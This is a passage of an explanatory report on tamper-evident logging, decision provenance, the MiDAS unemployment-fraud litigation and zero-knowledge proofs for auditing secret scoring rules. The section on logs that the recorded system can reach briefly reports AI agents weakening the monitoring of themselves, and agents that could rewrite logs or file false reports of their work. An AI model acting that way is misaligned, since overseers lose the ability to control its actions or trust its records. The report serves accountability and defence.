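The log exposes tampering only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a company knows nobody will ever check a particular head, it can tamper with the entries that head fixes. An auditor need not check every head, but each one must have some chance of being checked. If the auditor picks one in 20 at random, a company that tampered under 50 different heads would have about an 8% chance of escaping detection (0.95 to the power of 50). But a company defending one lawsuit has reason to tamper only once, and its chance of escaping would be 95%. If the audit missed the change, the applicant would depend on the bank having kept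 the head from 3 March and being willing to produce it.

Crosby and Wallach also let each point in the tree carry a label that summarises the records below it. In a log of loan decisions, the label could be the lowest score in that part of the tree. A regulator who asked for every applicant scoring below 620 would get the list and a proof that it includes every such record in the log. Another label could give the date after which the company no longer has to keep any record in that part. After that, the company can delete the records and keep only the hash and the label, and an auditor can confirm that it deleted nothing too early. This partly reconciles permanent logs with the GDPR's limits on storage, although the company has to choose the labels when it creates the log. In 2009 the prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core.

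### Protecting earlier entries from an intruder

If a company publishes heads once a day, an intruder can rewrite every entry made since the last head. Forward-secure logging protects those entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee set out the idea in a 1997 technical report, and their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) supplies formal definitions, constructions and proofs of security.

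*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a practical design. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere, which could belong to the regulator. For each entry, the logging machine adds a link to a hash chain and computes an authentication code for that link, a short value that only someone with the current key can produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one.

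An intruder who takes over after entry 700 finds the key for entry 701. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the keys for entry 700 and earlier, or forge those entries. The regulator can compute every key from the starting one and check the whole log. The intruder also cannot cut off the end of the log unnoticed, because a complete log finishes with a closing entry, and the intruder lacks the key needed to write one at an earlier position.

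Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries the machine writes after an attacker takes it over. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing deletion requires something like a write-once disc, or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

A more basic difficulty in a dispute with the scoring company is that the design relies on the machine erasing its old keys, and the machine belongs to the likely defendant. The company could secretly keep a copy of the starting key and use it to rewrite the log. Someone at the regulator could also keep a copy, which would let the company argue that the regulator forged the entries. Forward security protects well against hackers and against an administrator who becomes dishonest later. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the log's owner may be dishonest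 from the beginning, which fits the loan case better.

### Logs that show different people different histories

A company that knows who holds its heads can keep two logs. It can show the bank a log in which the applicant's record includes the unpaid debt, and show the regulator one in which the debt is missing. Each log has a valid root and is consistent with its own earlier versions. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for secure information technology, calls this equivocation or a split-view attack. The bank and the regulator would catch it if they compared heads, but they may never think to do so.

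The best-known public logs belong to Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates that somebody else has obtained in the site's name. Logs in other fields are often modelled on Certificate Transparency, but stronger defences against split views are available. According to Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, newer logs of this kind improve on it in two ways. They use witnesses, and the user's software requires an inclusion proof before it accepts an entry, whereas a browser accepts a signed promise that the log will include the certificate.

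A witness is an independent party that signs the heads of other people's logs. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the procedure. The witness remembers the last head it signed for a log. When the log's operator presents a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one.

One honest witness can establish that no earlier entries were altered in the log it saw, but it takes several to rule out a second, conflicting log. Suppose the bank and the regulator both refuse any head without signatures from 10 of the same 15 witnesses. Two conflicting heads would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses will not do this, so the company would need at least five dishonest ones. If the bank and the regulator relied on separate lists of witnesses, the company could show a different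 log to each list without anyone noticing.

Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. These are less independent than 15 separate witnesses would be, because one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for all of them, and Transparency.dev calls for more organisations to take part. For credit scores, a regulator, a consumer group and a few banks could each run a witness device.

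Witnesses check only that a log grows properly, so somebody else has to check what the entries say. Valsorda's example is a directory in which people look up one another's encryption keys by email address. The owner of an address can search the log for keys that she never approved. Publishing the addresses would invite spam, and people could guess the addresses behind ordinary hashes, so Valsorda uses a special hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. If someone asks for her data to be deleted, the operator stops computing the hash for her address. Her entries stay in the log, but people can no longer tell which are hers. Loan applicants could look up their own records in the same way.

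### The gap between deciding and logging

Several recent designs apply these methods to AI systems. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) addresses the problem that an entry's length can reveal information. If most loan records take up 2 kilobytes and one takes up 40, an outsider might guess that the applicant had to submit medical letters. In Kao's design, every entry consists of the same number of hashes, for example one for the inputs, one for the output and one for the model version, followed by a signature. Kao found that 8 to 12 hashes are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. In a test with invented data, the prototype produced an entry in 28.4 microseconds on one processor core, or about 35,000 a second.

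Kao estimates that a million entries need a few gigabytes of storage, a trivial cost for a lender. Twelve 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature take 448 bytes per entry, or 448 megabytes for a million entries, so the estimate must allow generously for other data. Kao also proves a property called "non-equivocation", which in the paper means that nobody can find two different sequences of entries that end in the same chain value. The proof does not rule out a split view, because a company that runs two logs has two different chain values. The design still needs witnesses, or some other way to make sure that everyone sees the same head.

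Neither hashes nor signatures help if the computer crashes before it has stored the entry, a problem that *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines. If the scoring company sends the bank a score of 612 at 14:02:11 and leaves logging it until a moment later, a power cut in between destroys the record when the bank already has the score. The only way to prevent this is to store the record before releasing the result, which makes the applicant and the bank wait for the record to be written to disk.

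Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt with every decision. The receipt contains a hash of the record and its number in the log, and states whether the record had reached permanent storage. The company can choose between speed and safety, and Beshane measured both on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four requests in progress at a time:

| When the software answers | Median delay | Decisions per second | If the power fails just afterwards |
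|---|---|---|---|
| After the decision, with no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 | No evidence exists |
| After handing the record to the operating system | 142 microseconds | 27,193 | The record may be lost, and the receipt warns of this |
| After the disk confirms that it has stored the record | 16 milliseconds | About 242 | The record survives, if the disk works as its maker describes |

The safest setting is more than a hundred times slower than the middle one. That would matter to a company that checks card payments, but it hardly matters for loans. At 242 decisions a second, a company could score a million applicants in about 70 minutes, and no applicant would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A scoring company that blamed a crash for a missing record would therefore have to explain why it had not used the safest setting.

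After a crash, the prototype discards an entry only if it is the last one and incomplete. It will not start if any complete entry is damaged or if a number is missing from the sequence. If the bank never received its answer and sends the same application again, the prototype returns the original decision without adding a second log entry. It also stops when it cannot write to the disk, so a full disk would halt lending until somebody fixed it. Checking and sorting 100,000 records after a restart took just under a second.

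The figures come from one computer running one simple decision rule, so a full scoring service would be slower. Beshane is unusually open about such problems. An earlier paper on the same project reported speeds that the published software could not reproduce, and the new version drops the parts that did not work.

### Missing entries and false entries

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but no comparable proof shows that the log contains every decision. If the scoring company scores 1,000,000 applicants and logs only 999,990 of them, the tree will still be valid. Numbering the entries exposes the removal of entry 500, but not a decision that never received a number. Zhang deliberately designed PunkGo, for example, to leave no entry for an action it refuses. A lender that did the same with applications it rejected as incomplete would have no record of people who might have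 good grounds for complaint.

The best remedy is to make logging a condition of using the result. If the bank's software rejects any score that arrives without an inclusion proof or a signed receipt, the scoring company cannot sell a decision that it leaves out of the log. The bank then holds evidence that the record existed, and if the company later fails to produce the record, the receipt proves that it is missing. A receipt alone is slightly weaker than an inclusion proof, because Beshane's software adds records to the signed tree in batches and the company could drop a record before the next batch, although the receipt would still expose the omission.

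This relies on the bank to keep the receipt, but the bank may also be a defendant and may prefer not to have it. Printing the receipt's code on the refusal letter would give the applicant a copy at almost no cost.

A log that stores only hashes can also fail when the tree still holds the hash of the applicant's record but the company reports that it has lost the record itself. Valsorda stresses that the operator must save the original before logging its hash, because an outsider cannot tell a lost original from one that the operator is hiding.

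False entries are harder to deal with. If the scoring company falsely records on 3 March that it counted no unpaid debt, the tree will preserve that entry just as it would a true one. The false record of a dispute that Brandes invented passed every automatic check, and it would pass the tree's checks too. Crosby and Wallach accept that whoever submits an entry can submit garbage, and promise only that nobody can hide or change it later.

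A tamper-evident log makes lying harder because the company has to falsify a record when it writes it, before it knows which of its million applicants will sue or what they will allege. The false record would also have to match the phone company's reports, the bank's copy of the score and anything the applicant may have kept. Few companies would do this to guard against a single complaint. A company with a systematic secret, such as an input it is not allowed to use, might do so, because it would know from the start what to leave out of every record. The log also doesn't detect honest mistakes. If a configuration file gives the model version as 4.2 while the server runs 4.1, every entry will record the wrong version, and the proofs that the log is unaltered will still succeed.

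### Logs that the recorded system can reach

An ordinary scoring model only takes in numbers and returns a number, so it cannot alter the log, but an AI agent that can run commands on the company's servers may be able to. Schneier and Kelsey's warning about intruders applies to such an agent, since whoever controls the logging machine decides what it writes. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them.

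The usual solution is a separate logging program that the agent can send entries to but cannot change, as in PunkGo. In one test, Zhang bypassed the program and edited the third of five stored entries directly, and the altered entry no longer matched the root. But someone with administrator rights could stop the program, edit the entry and rebuild the whole tree, a case Zhang excludes from the guarantees. An agent with those rights could do the same. Sending each head to a witness outside the company makes such changes detectable in all entries up to the last head sent, no matter who or what controls the machine.

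Even with separation, log entries can be false. When an agent runs a command, PunkGo stores the agent's own report of the result. It checks the report's format, but not whether the files the report refers to exist. If an agent reads an applicant's bank statements and reports that it found no late payments, the log proves only that the agent made that report. To find out what the agent did, the company has to record the agent's activity at a point that the agent cannot avoid, such as the server that provides the statements.

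### Signatures that must last for years

If a company keeps decision records for ten years, as Mahale proposes, a receipt issued in 2026 may be needed as evidence in court in 2036. Its signature is convincing only while nobody but the signer can produce it. If somebody discovers in 2032 how to forge signatures of that type, a receipt dated 2026 could have been forged shortly before the trial. The scoring company could also claim that a receipt it did issue was forged, and the applicant would have trouble proving otherwise.

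A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, including Ed25519 signatures, which Beshane's prototype uses. Beshane leaves replacing old keys to future work. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand such computers. Advances in mathematics could also break a signature method, even without a quantum computer. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies said each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether Ed25519 is affected. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

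A company that starts a log now can sign it with a post-quantum method. The signatures are larger. Those made with ML-DSA, one of the new standards, take at least 2,420 bytes each, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The signatures for a million receipts would therefore take up 2.4 gigabytes instead of 64 megabytes, which is still very little storage.

Existing logs need new signatures before the old signature method fails. A signature added in 2027 shows that the data existed in 2027, when the old signatures were still trustworthy. If the new signature is added after the old method has failed, the data might already have been forged. One signature on a root covers every record below it, so ten years of daily heads would need only about 3,650 new signatures. Witnesses or a regulator should sign as well as the company. The bank's receipts are signed individually, so the bank should also obtain an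 inclusion proof connecting each receipt to a newly signed root.

Hashes usually stay secure longer than signatures, and a root printed in a newspaper in 2026 remains good evidence even if every signature from that year becomes worthless. But hash functions also weaken over time. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. This kind of attack lets a company prepare two versions of a new record with the same hash, log that hash, and decide after the applicant complains which version to show the court. It does not let anyone replace an old record whose hash is already public.

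## Tracing a decision through several companies

A company can keep a complete, unaltered log and still pass on another company's mistake. The record of the refusal on 3 March lists the applicant's monthly income as €2,900 and the application form as the source. Suppose she earns €3,400 and has a copy of the form showing that she wrote that figure. The scoring company recorded exactly what the bank sent it, so its log will not show how €3,400 became €2,900.

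In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the inputs that led to a decision, how the decision was made, and its effects on other systems. This record would include the choices people made when designing a system as well as what the system did. They point out that people usually lose track of data once it passes from one program or organisation to another. They also argue that legal questions are mostly about who was involved and what they did with the data, rather than how a model works inside. Those questions can often be answered from records of data flows, even if the model stays secret.

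### The refusal as a graph

PROV is a standard vocabulary for this kind of record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2013. PROV represents history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a figure or a model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

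Each row of the table is one activity in the history of the refusal. The table includes a company that the bank did not mention in its letter but pays to check applicants' incomes against their payslips.

| Activity | Agent | Entities it used | Entity it generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income check, 2 March | Payroll-data company | Payslip for February | Income figure of €2,900 |
| File preparation, 3 March, 14:01 | Bank | Application form (income €3,400); income figure of €2,900 | Application 48213 (income €2,900) |
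| Scoring, 14:02 | Scoring company | Application 48213; credit register entries; model version 4.2 | Score of 612 |
| Lending decision, 14:09 | Bank | Score of 612; lending policy version 9 | Refusal |

An investigator starts at the refusal and works backwards:

1. The lending decision used the score of 612, which came from the scoring run.
2. The scoring run used application 48213, which already gave the income as €2,900. The scoring company therefore did not introduce the error.
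3. The bank prepared application 48213 from two different income figures and kept the lower one.
4. The lower figure came from the payroll-data company, which took it from the February payslip.

The payroll-data company supplied the wrong figure, but it may not be to blame. If the payslip shows €3,400, the company misread it. If the payslip shows €2,900 because the applicant took a week of unpaid leave, the company reported it correctly, and the mistake was to treat February as a normal month. Either way, the bank replaced her figure without asking her. An expert would also rerun version 4.2 with an income of €3,400 to see whether she would have got the loan without the error.

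In PROV, recording that the scoring run "used" a file containing her income doesn't establish that her income affected the score. Someone has to record that separately, with the relation "was derived from". This distinction partly answers Janssen's objection to bare logs. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, as the cloud company does for the scoring company, and which instructions an agent followed, such as the bank's lending policy.

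The graph can also be followed forwards to find who else received the data. If the payroll-data company sent the same €2,900 figure to three other lenders, they may have refused her too. Under the GDPR, a company that corrects personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It can do this only if it kept a list of recipients. Singh and colleagues want each company to record when it shared data, with whom and on what conditions.

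Some scientists use PROV, and the FHIR standard for exchanging medical records bases its provenance entries on it. Its use for loans has not gone much beyond demonstrations. Around 2020, researchers led by Dong Huynh recorded an invented loan application in PROV and generated explanations for the applicant from the resulting graph.

### Signatures, component lists and request numbers

The graph is useful only if its labels mean the same thing to everyone. "Model version 4.2" has to refer to one particular file, and "48213" has to refer to the same application at both the bank and the scoring company.

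In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Nvidia began signing the models in its public catalogue the same year. If the scoring company had built version 4.2 on a model it downloaded, the signature would confirm that it had started from the publisher's original, but not that the server ran version 4.2 on 3 March. The tool can also sign a dataset, but somebody still has to record which datasets went into which model. Signed records of training runs would do this, but they are still mostly proposals and pilots.

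A bill of materials lists the components of a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had fields for AI models and datasets since 2023 and 2024 respectively. Lists of ordinary software components are already common. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, makes them compulsory for software products from December 2027, but the list only has to cover top-level components, and the maker does not have to publish it. A scoring service that the bank reaches over the internet may fall outside the Act. Component lists are most useful when somebody finds a fault. If a dataset turns out to contain incorrect incomes, the list shows which model versions used it, and the version number in each decision record shows which applicants were affected. The list would probably leave out the payroll-data company, because it supplied a fact about one person rather than a part of the system.

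Request numbers connect one company's records to another's. Under Trace Context, another W3C standard, the bank's software creates a random 32-character number and attaches it to requests to the payroll-data company and the scoring company. Each company logs the number and attaches it to any further requests. Two years later, an investigator could search every company's log for the same number.

Software companies use Trace Context widely, but mainly to find out why something is slow or broken. They often keep only a sample of the traces, and not for long. The standard also allows a company to discard an incoming number at the entrance to its network and start a new one. This is a sensible defence against attacks, but it can remove the link between two companies' records, which is where the investigator most needs it. The number also doesn't identify the software that answered, so the reply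 should include the model version. Some language model providers already return a dated version name with each answer.

A lender could therefore get most of the parts today. But it is still only a proposal to combine them into a trace that follows one person's application through every company and is kept for as long as she can sue.

### Whether any company can see the whole chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, doubt that examining any one company more closely will be enough. They start from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems, which teams build partly from other people's components. Cobbe, Veale and Singh think the problem has since changed. A company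 that buys and installs a component at least has the component, whereas one that rents a service sends data out and gets an answer back, and the supplier controls everything in between. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which in turn depends on thermometers that other people own.

Each company controls one part of the chain and may know little about companies even one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon. The chain also keeps changing as companies switch suppliers and suppliers update their services. Large providers usually offer smaller customers a standard contract and do little to check who they are or what they plan to do. Cobbe, Veale and Singh conclude that it has become much harder to work out who should be held to account, but not that nobody ever can be. They deliberately offer no technical or organisational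 remedy.

One possible reply is that no company needs to see the whole chain, as long as someone can reconstruct it afterwards. Each row of the table above could come from a different company's records. If the bank's contracts required every supplier to log the shared request number, name its own suppliers and keep its records for as long as the bank does, a court or regulator could assemble the graph when a dispute arose. For a loan, this seems technically workable because the chain is short and changes slowly.

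The contracts are the harder part. Singh and colleagues note that the GDPR already requires some audit terms. A company that decides how personal data will be used, called a controller, must have a contract that lets it audit any company that processes the data on its behalf. That covers the cloud company, which works for the scoring company. It probably doesn't cover the scoring company, because credit agencies usually count as controllers themselves, so the contract that matters most to the applicant need not include an audit clause. Article 25 of the AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, but this requirement is postponed until December 2027. A small scoring company that rents a language model from a much larger company also can't dictate the terms of their agreement.

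A complete trace also becomes less likely as more companies hold parts of it. If each of four companies has a 90% chance of still having its part when the dispute begins, and the losses are independent, the chance of a complete trace is about 66% (0.9 to the power of 4).

### Decisions shared among AI agents

AI agents can create a supply chain within a single decision. Suppose the scoring company replaces its model with a coordinating agent that sends one agent to collect payslips, another to estimate the applicant's income and a third to propose a score. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov argues that the evidence for such a decision is fragmented. Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, and the logs share no ID for the decision. They record what the agents did but seldom why the agents were allowed to do it. If the first agent fetched only the February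 payslip, the reason may have been in an instruction that the software deleted when the task ended.

Solozobov rates four kinds of system by how many of six types of evidence they produce without extra work. The six include the logic of the decision, its thresholds and any human override. Rule-based systems produce five of the six, systems that combine a model with rules produce three, and a model with human review produces one. Groups of agents built on large language models produce none of the six automatically and in full, though some of the evidence may still be recoverable. These are one author's ratings rather than measurements.

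The proposed remedy, which nobody has tested, resembles the request numbers. Each agent would record the task it received, the limits on what it could do, the checks it made, the work it passed on and its result, along with an identifier linking its record to that of the agent that gave it the task. Language models can invent reasons after the event, so Solozobov wants software checks to back up the reasons the agents give. Even then, Solozobov estimates that four of the six types of evidence would be partly available and none fully. If another company provides one of the agents, the scoring company cannot make that provider produce these records.

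Solozobov also claims, too strongly, that it is impossible to work out which agent was responsible without linked records. An investigator may be able to reconstruct a good deal from the messages between the agents, which Guda and colleagues relied on, but only if somebody happened to keep them.

In any system, linked records can still carry an incorrect income figure from start to finish. Companies usually discover such errors when somebody complains. Solozobov points out that wrong decisions leave no sign of a problem where people have no accessible way to appeal, as can happen when software suspends welfare payments.

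### MiDAS and its suppliers

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency says that errors in the system led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Five of the people accused sued agency staff and the companies behind MiDAS in a case that ran from 2017 to 2024.

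*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a December opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. The system followed decision trees, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It compared what employers had reported with what claimants had said, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. MiDAS classified the case as fraud if the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain boxes, even if they wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and took it from tax refunds and wages if necessary.

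Four organisations had a part in it:

| Organisation | What it supplied | Main evidence of its role |
|---|---|---|
| The state agency | The decision trees, and final approval of policies and forms | Testimony from its managers |
| FAST Enterprises | The software, which it configured for the agency; templates for letters and questionnaires; staff training | Its 2011 contract and its bid |
| CSG Government Solutions | Advice on detecting fraud; help in writing the request for bids; the office that managed the project | Its contracts, its written recommendations and the request for bids |
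| SAS Institute | A separate program that flagged suspicious claims for investigators | Its contract and the date the program went live |

SAS was the first company to leave the case, largely because its program went live on 11 June 2015, after the agency had issued the last of the five plaintiffs' fraud findings in May. In August 2020 the same district court dismissed the claim against SAS, which the plaintiffs had already stopped pursuing, because their injuries were not traceable to anything SAS had done.

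FAST and CSG argued that agency employees, not MiDAS, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The system's log helped to check this claim. As a case moved through stages such as "pending adjudication" and "determination issued", the log recorded for each change either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that MiDAS had made the change itself. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log had "batch" beside the stages in which the agency issued the finding and closed the case. Those two changes came a few seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appeared beside every relevant entry but one.

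The court gave the companies' argument little weight because employees had to apply the same decision trees as the software. The log recorded who pressed the button, but this did not show that anyone had exercised judgement. The plaintiffs also complained of inadequate notice of the accusations, which would have been a problem whether an employee or the software made the decision.

Khadija Cole's case shows how easily the record of how a figure was calculated can be lost. According to the agency's notice, she had earned exactly $733.45 and been overpaid exactly $362 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. The identical weekly earnings suggest that somebody divided a total evenly between the weeks, a practice called income spreading, which CSG had recommended for cases without better information. A person who earned the whole sum in a few weeks could have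 been entitled to benefits in the others. If the notice had said that the weekly figures were averages, Cole would have had an obvious reason to challenge them.

FAST and CSG also argued that the agency had made all the policy decisions and that they had only carried them out or given advice. In December 2020 the court held that the injuries were traceable enough to both companies for the case to continue. It rejected FAST's claim to have only followed orders. The question was closer for CSG, because advice alone might not have been enough, but CSG had also managed the project.

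The court applied a stricter test of causation in its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. It asked whether the harm would have happened without each company, and whether the agency's wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of what the company did. It found enough evidence on both points for a jury to consider. As evidence against CSG, the plaintiffs could cite the request for bids, which called for a system able to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", although CSG could respond that it had earlier recommended having an examiner review each decision.

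The court thought FAST had the better argument because it may have had very little control over policy. But its contract made it responsible for templates that met legal requirements when delivered, and its bid described a system that would comply with the law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the defective notices. A record of who made each change to the drafts might have settled that. The court also rejected FAST's good-faith defence because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

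In Michigan, a supplier could be liable for what its customer did next if that was foreseeable. This test is more generous to claimants than the one the Second Circuit later applied to CoreLogic, which limited liability under the Fair Housing Act to the first step in the causal chain. But the Michigan claim was that the companies had helped a state agency violate the constitutional right to due process, so the loan applicant could not simply bring the same claim against a private bank's supplier.

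No jury decided whether FAST or CSG was liable. The court refused to let the five plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, and it dismissed the claim of one of them, Hyon Pak. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity. It reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and chances to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and that no clearly established law made that procedure unlawful. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the plaintiffs dropped them in January 2024, as Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. The four settled for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each, according to the headline of InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

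Most of the compensation came from the state. In a separate case, a Michigan court gave final approval that same month to a $20 million settlement with the agency, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people were eligible, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency had taken their money without giving them a chance to respond, and they made up fewer than one in ten of those it had wrongly accused.

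## Proving that a secret rule was applied as declared

The court in the MiDAS case could describe the rules the software followed, but SCHUFA kept its rules secret, as most scoring companies would. An applicant in OQ's position therefore cannot tell whether the company scored her by the same rule as everyone else. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to check this without seeing the rule. The company publishes a commitment to its rule before it makes any decisions. A commitment is a short code that fixes a secret value so that others can check the value later. For each decision, the company also provides commitments to the applicant's data and to the result, along with a mathematical proof that applying the rule to the data gives that result.

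Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity. It means that the company fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently, whether or not the rules are good.

### Why publishing the code does not settle the question

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair. It is not sufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and no general method can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property. Code is even less informative for machine learning, because it describes how the model learns, while the rule lies in the numbers the software derived from the training data.

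Even if the scoring company published those numbers too, it could publish version 4.2 and use a different version for applicants from one district. The applicant could catch this by running her own data through the published model, but only if she knew exactly which data the company had used and the model used no randomness.

Each year the US State Department holds a lottery for diversity visas, putting applicants from each country in random order and offering up to 50,000 visas to those at the top. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, and programming errors made the first announced results of the 2012 lottery wrong. Publishing the code would not reassure anyone, because the program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system and a second run gives different winners. Kroll and colleagues suggest starting from a seed, a short recorded number from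 which the program computes all its random choices. If the seed combines numbers from several parties who do not trust each other, the department cannot pick one that suits it. A scoring company that used a language model could record a seed in the same way.

In their view, a proof can show that the company followed its rule without revealing the rule, so disclosure is not necessary. They think some secrecy is legitimate. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them, and a lender cannot publish its customers' finances.

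For a single lawsuit about an ordinary scoring model, it is often simpler for the court to give the model file and the decision record to an expert bound to confidentiality, who can run the decision again. Proofs are more useful when a million applicants want assurance and only a handful will ever reach a court.

### Committing to the model, the threshold and the data

The simplest commitment is a hash of the secret value joined to a long random number. With H for the hash function, m for the secret value and r for the random number:

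c = H( m ‖ r )

The company publishes c and keeps m and r. The code c does not reveal m, because nobody can try every possible r. The company can later open the commitment by handing over m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash. It cannot open the commitment to a different value, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, except that it is very easy to copy and needs no guard.

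For the loan, the steps would be as follows:

1. On 1 February, the scoring company publishes a commitment to model version 4.2, and the bank publishes one to its threshold of 620.
2. On 3 March, the scoring company commits to the applicant's data and to the score of 612.
3. The bank commits to the refusal.
4. The scoring company proves that the committed model gives the committed score for the committed data. The bank proves that the score is below the committed threshold.

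Together, the two proofs show that y = f(rule, x), where y is the refusal, f is the calculation, x is the data, and the rule consists of the model and the threshold. Neither the applicant nor the public learns the model's weights, and the public learns nothing about the applicant.

A commitment from 1 February shows that the company did not adjust the model after seeing her application. The company must also use the same commitment for every applicant. If it published fifty commitments in February, each to a different model, it could choose a convenient one for each applicant. A regulator should therefore insist on one model at a time and a public date for every change.

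A company can commit to gibberish, or pretend to lose the random number so that nobody can open the commitment. It will then be obvious that something is wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could punish the company and assume the worst about the missing contents. The proof in step 4 largely prevents the problem, because a company cannot prove that gibberish gives 612.

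### How a proof can hide the numbers it is about

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, suppose version 4.2 were a scorecard that starts at 660 points and subtracts 40 for an unpaid debt and 8 for the card balance, giving 612. The company wants to prove the total without revealing the starting score or the deductions.

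It can use a kind of commitment that people can add up. With g and h as two suitable public numbers, a commitment to m is

C(m) = gᵐ × hʳ

where r is again random. For any value of m, some r would give the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about m. The company commits to 660, −40 and −8, using the random numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃. Anyone can multiply the three published codes together:

C(660) × C(−40) × C(−8) = g⁶¹² × h^(r₁+r₂+r₃)

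The product is a commitment to 612. If the company reveals 612 and the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃, anyone can confirm the total, but nobody learns how many points she lost for the debt. The company must also show that its committed scorecard assigns −40 to one unpaid debt. It does this by proving that the pair (one debt, −40) appears in the committed table, without revealing where.

To prove that the score is below 620 without publishing it, the bank has to show that 619 minus the score is not negative. Here the difference is 7, which is 4 + 2 + 1, so the bank commits to the binary digits of 7 and proves that each is 0 or 1. A score of 630 would give −11, and no set of such digits adds up to a negative number. Comparing two numbers therefore takes several small proofs, unlike adding them, which takes none.

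Larger models need a more general method. Real systems differ in the details, but they broadly do the following:

1. Turn every number into a whole number. At a scale of 65,536, for example, a weight of 0.25 becomes 16,384.
2. Write the calculation as a long list of equations that use only addition and multiplication, with tables of values for everything else.
3. Commit to the weights, the applicant's data and every intermediate result.
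4. Combine all the equations into one with a random number r. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the differences between the two sides of each equation, they should all be zero, and so should e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + …
5. Prove that the combined equation holds, using extra random numbers to mask anything that could reveal the secrets.

The fourth step makes checking quick. If even one of a billion equations is false, fewer than a billion values of r make the sum zero. Software picks r from about 10⁷⁶ possible values, so a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. It usually computes r by hashing the commitments, so the company cannot choose r, and anyone can check the proof later without contacting the company.

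### What it costs to prove one output

A scorecard with 30 inputs needs about 30 multiplications. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a single pass of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, needs more than 100 million. Writing out the pass as one list takes more than a billion equations. To prove each equation, the company's computer has to do arithmetic on numbers of around 77 digits, whereas an ordinary run of the model uses short, rounded numbers.

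Neural networks also use functions, such as exponentials, that can't be written as a few additions and multiplications. Wang replaces each function with a table of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that every value the model used is in the table. The rounding had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the three models Wang tested.

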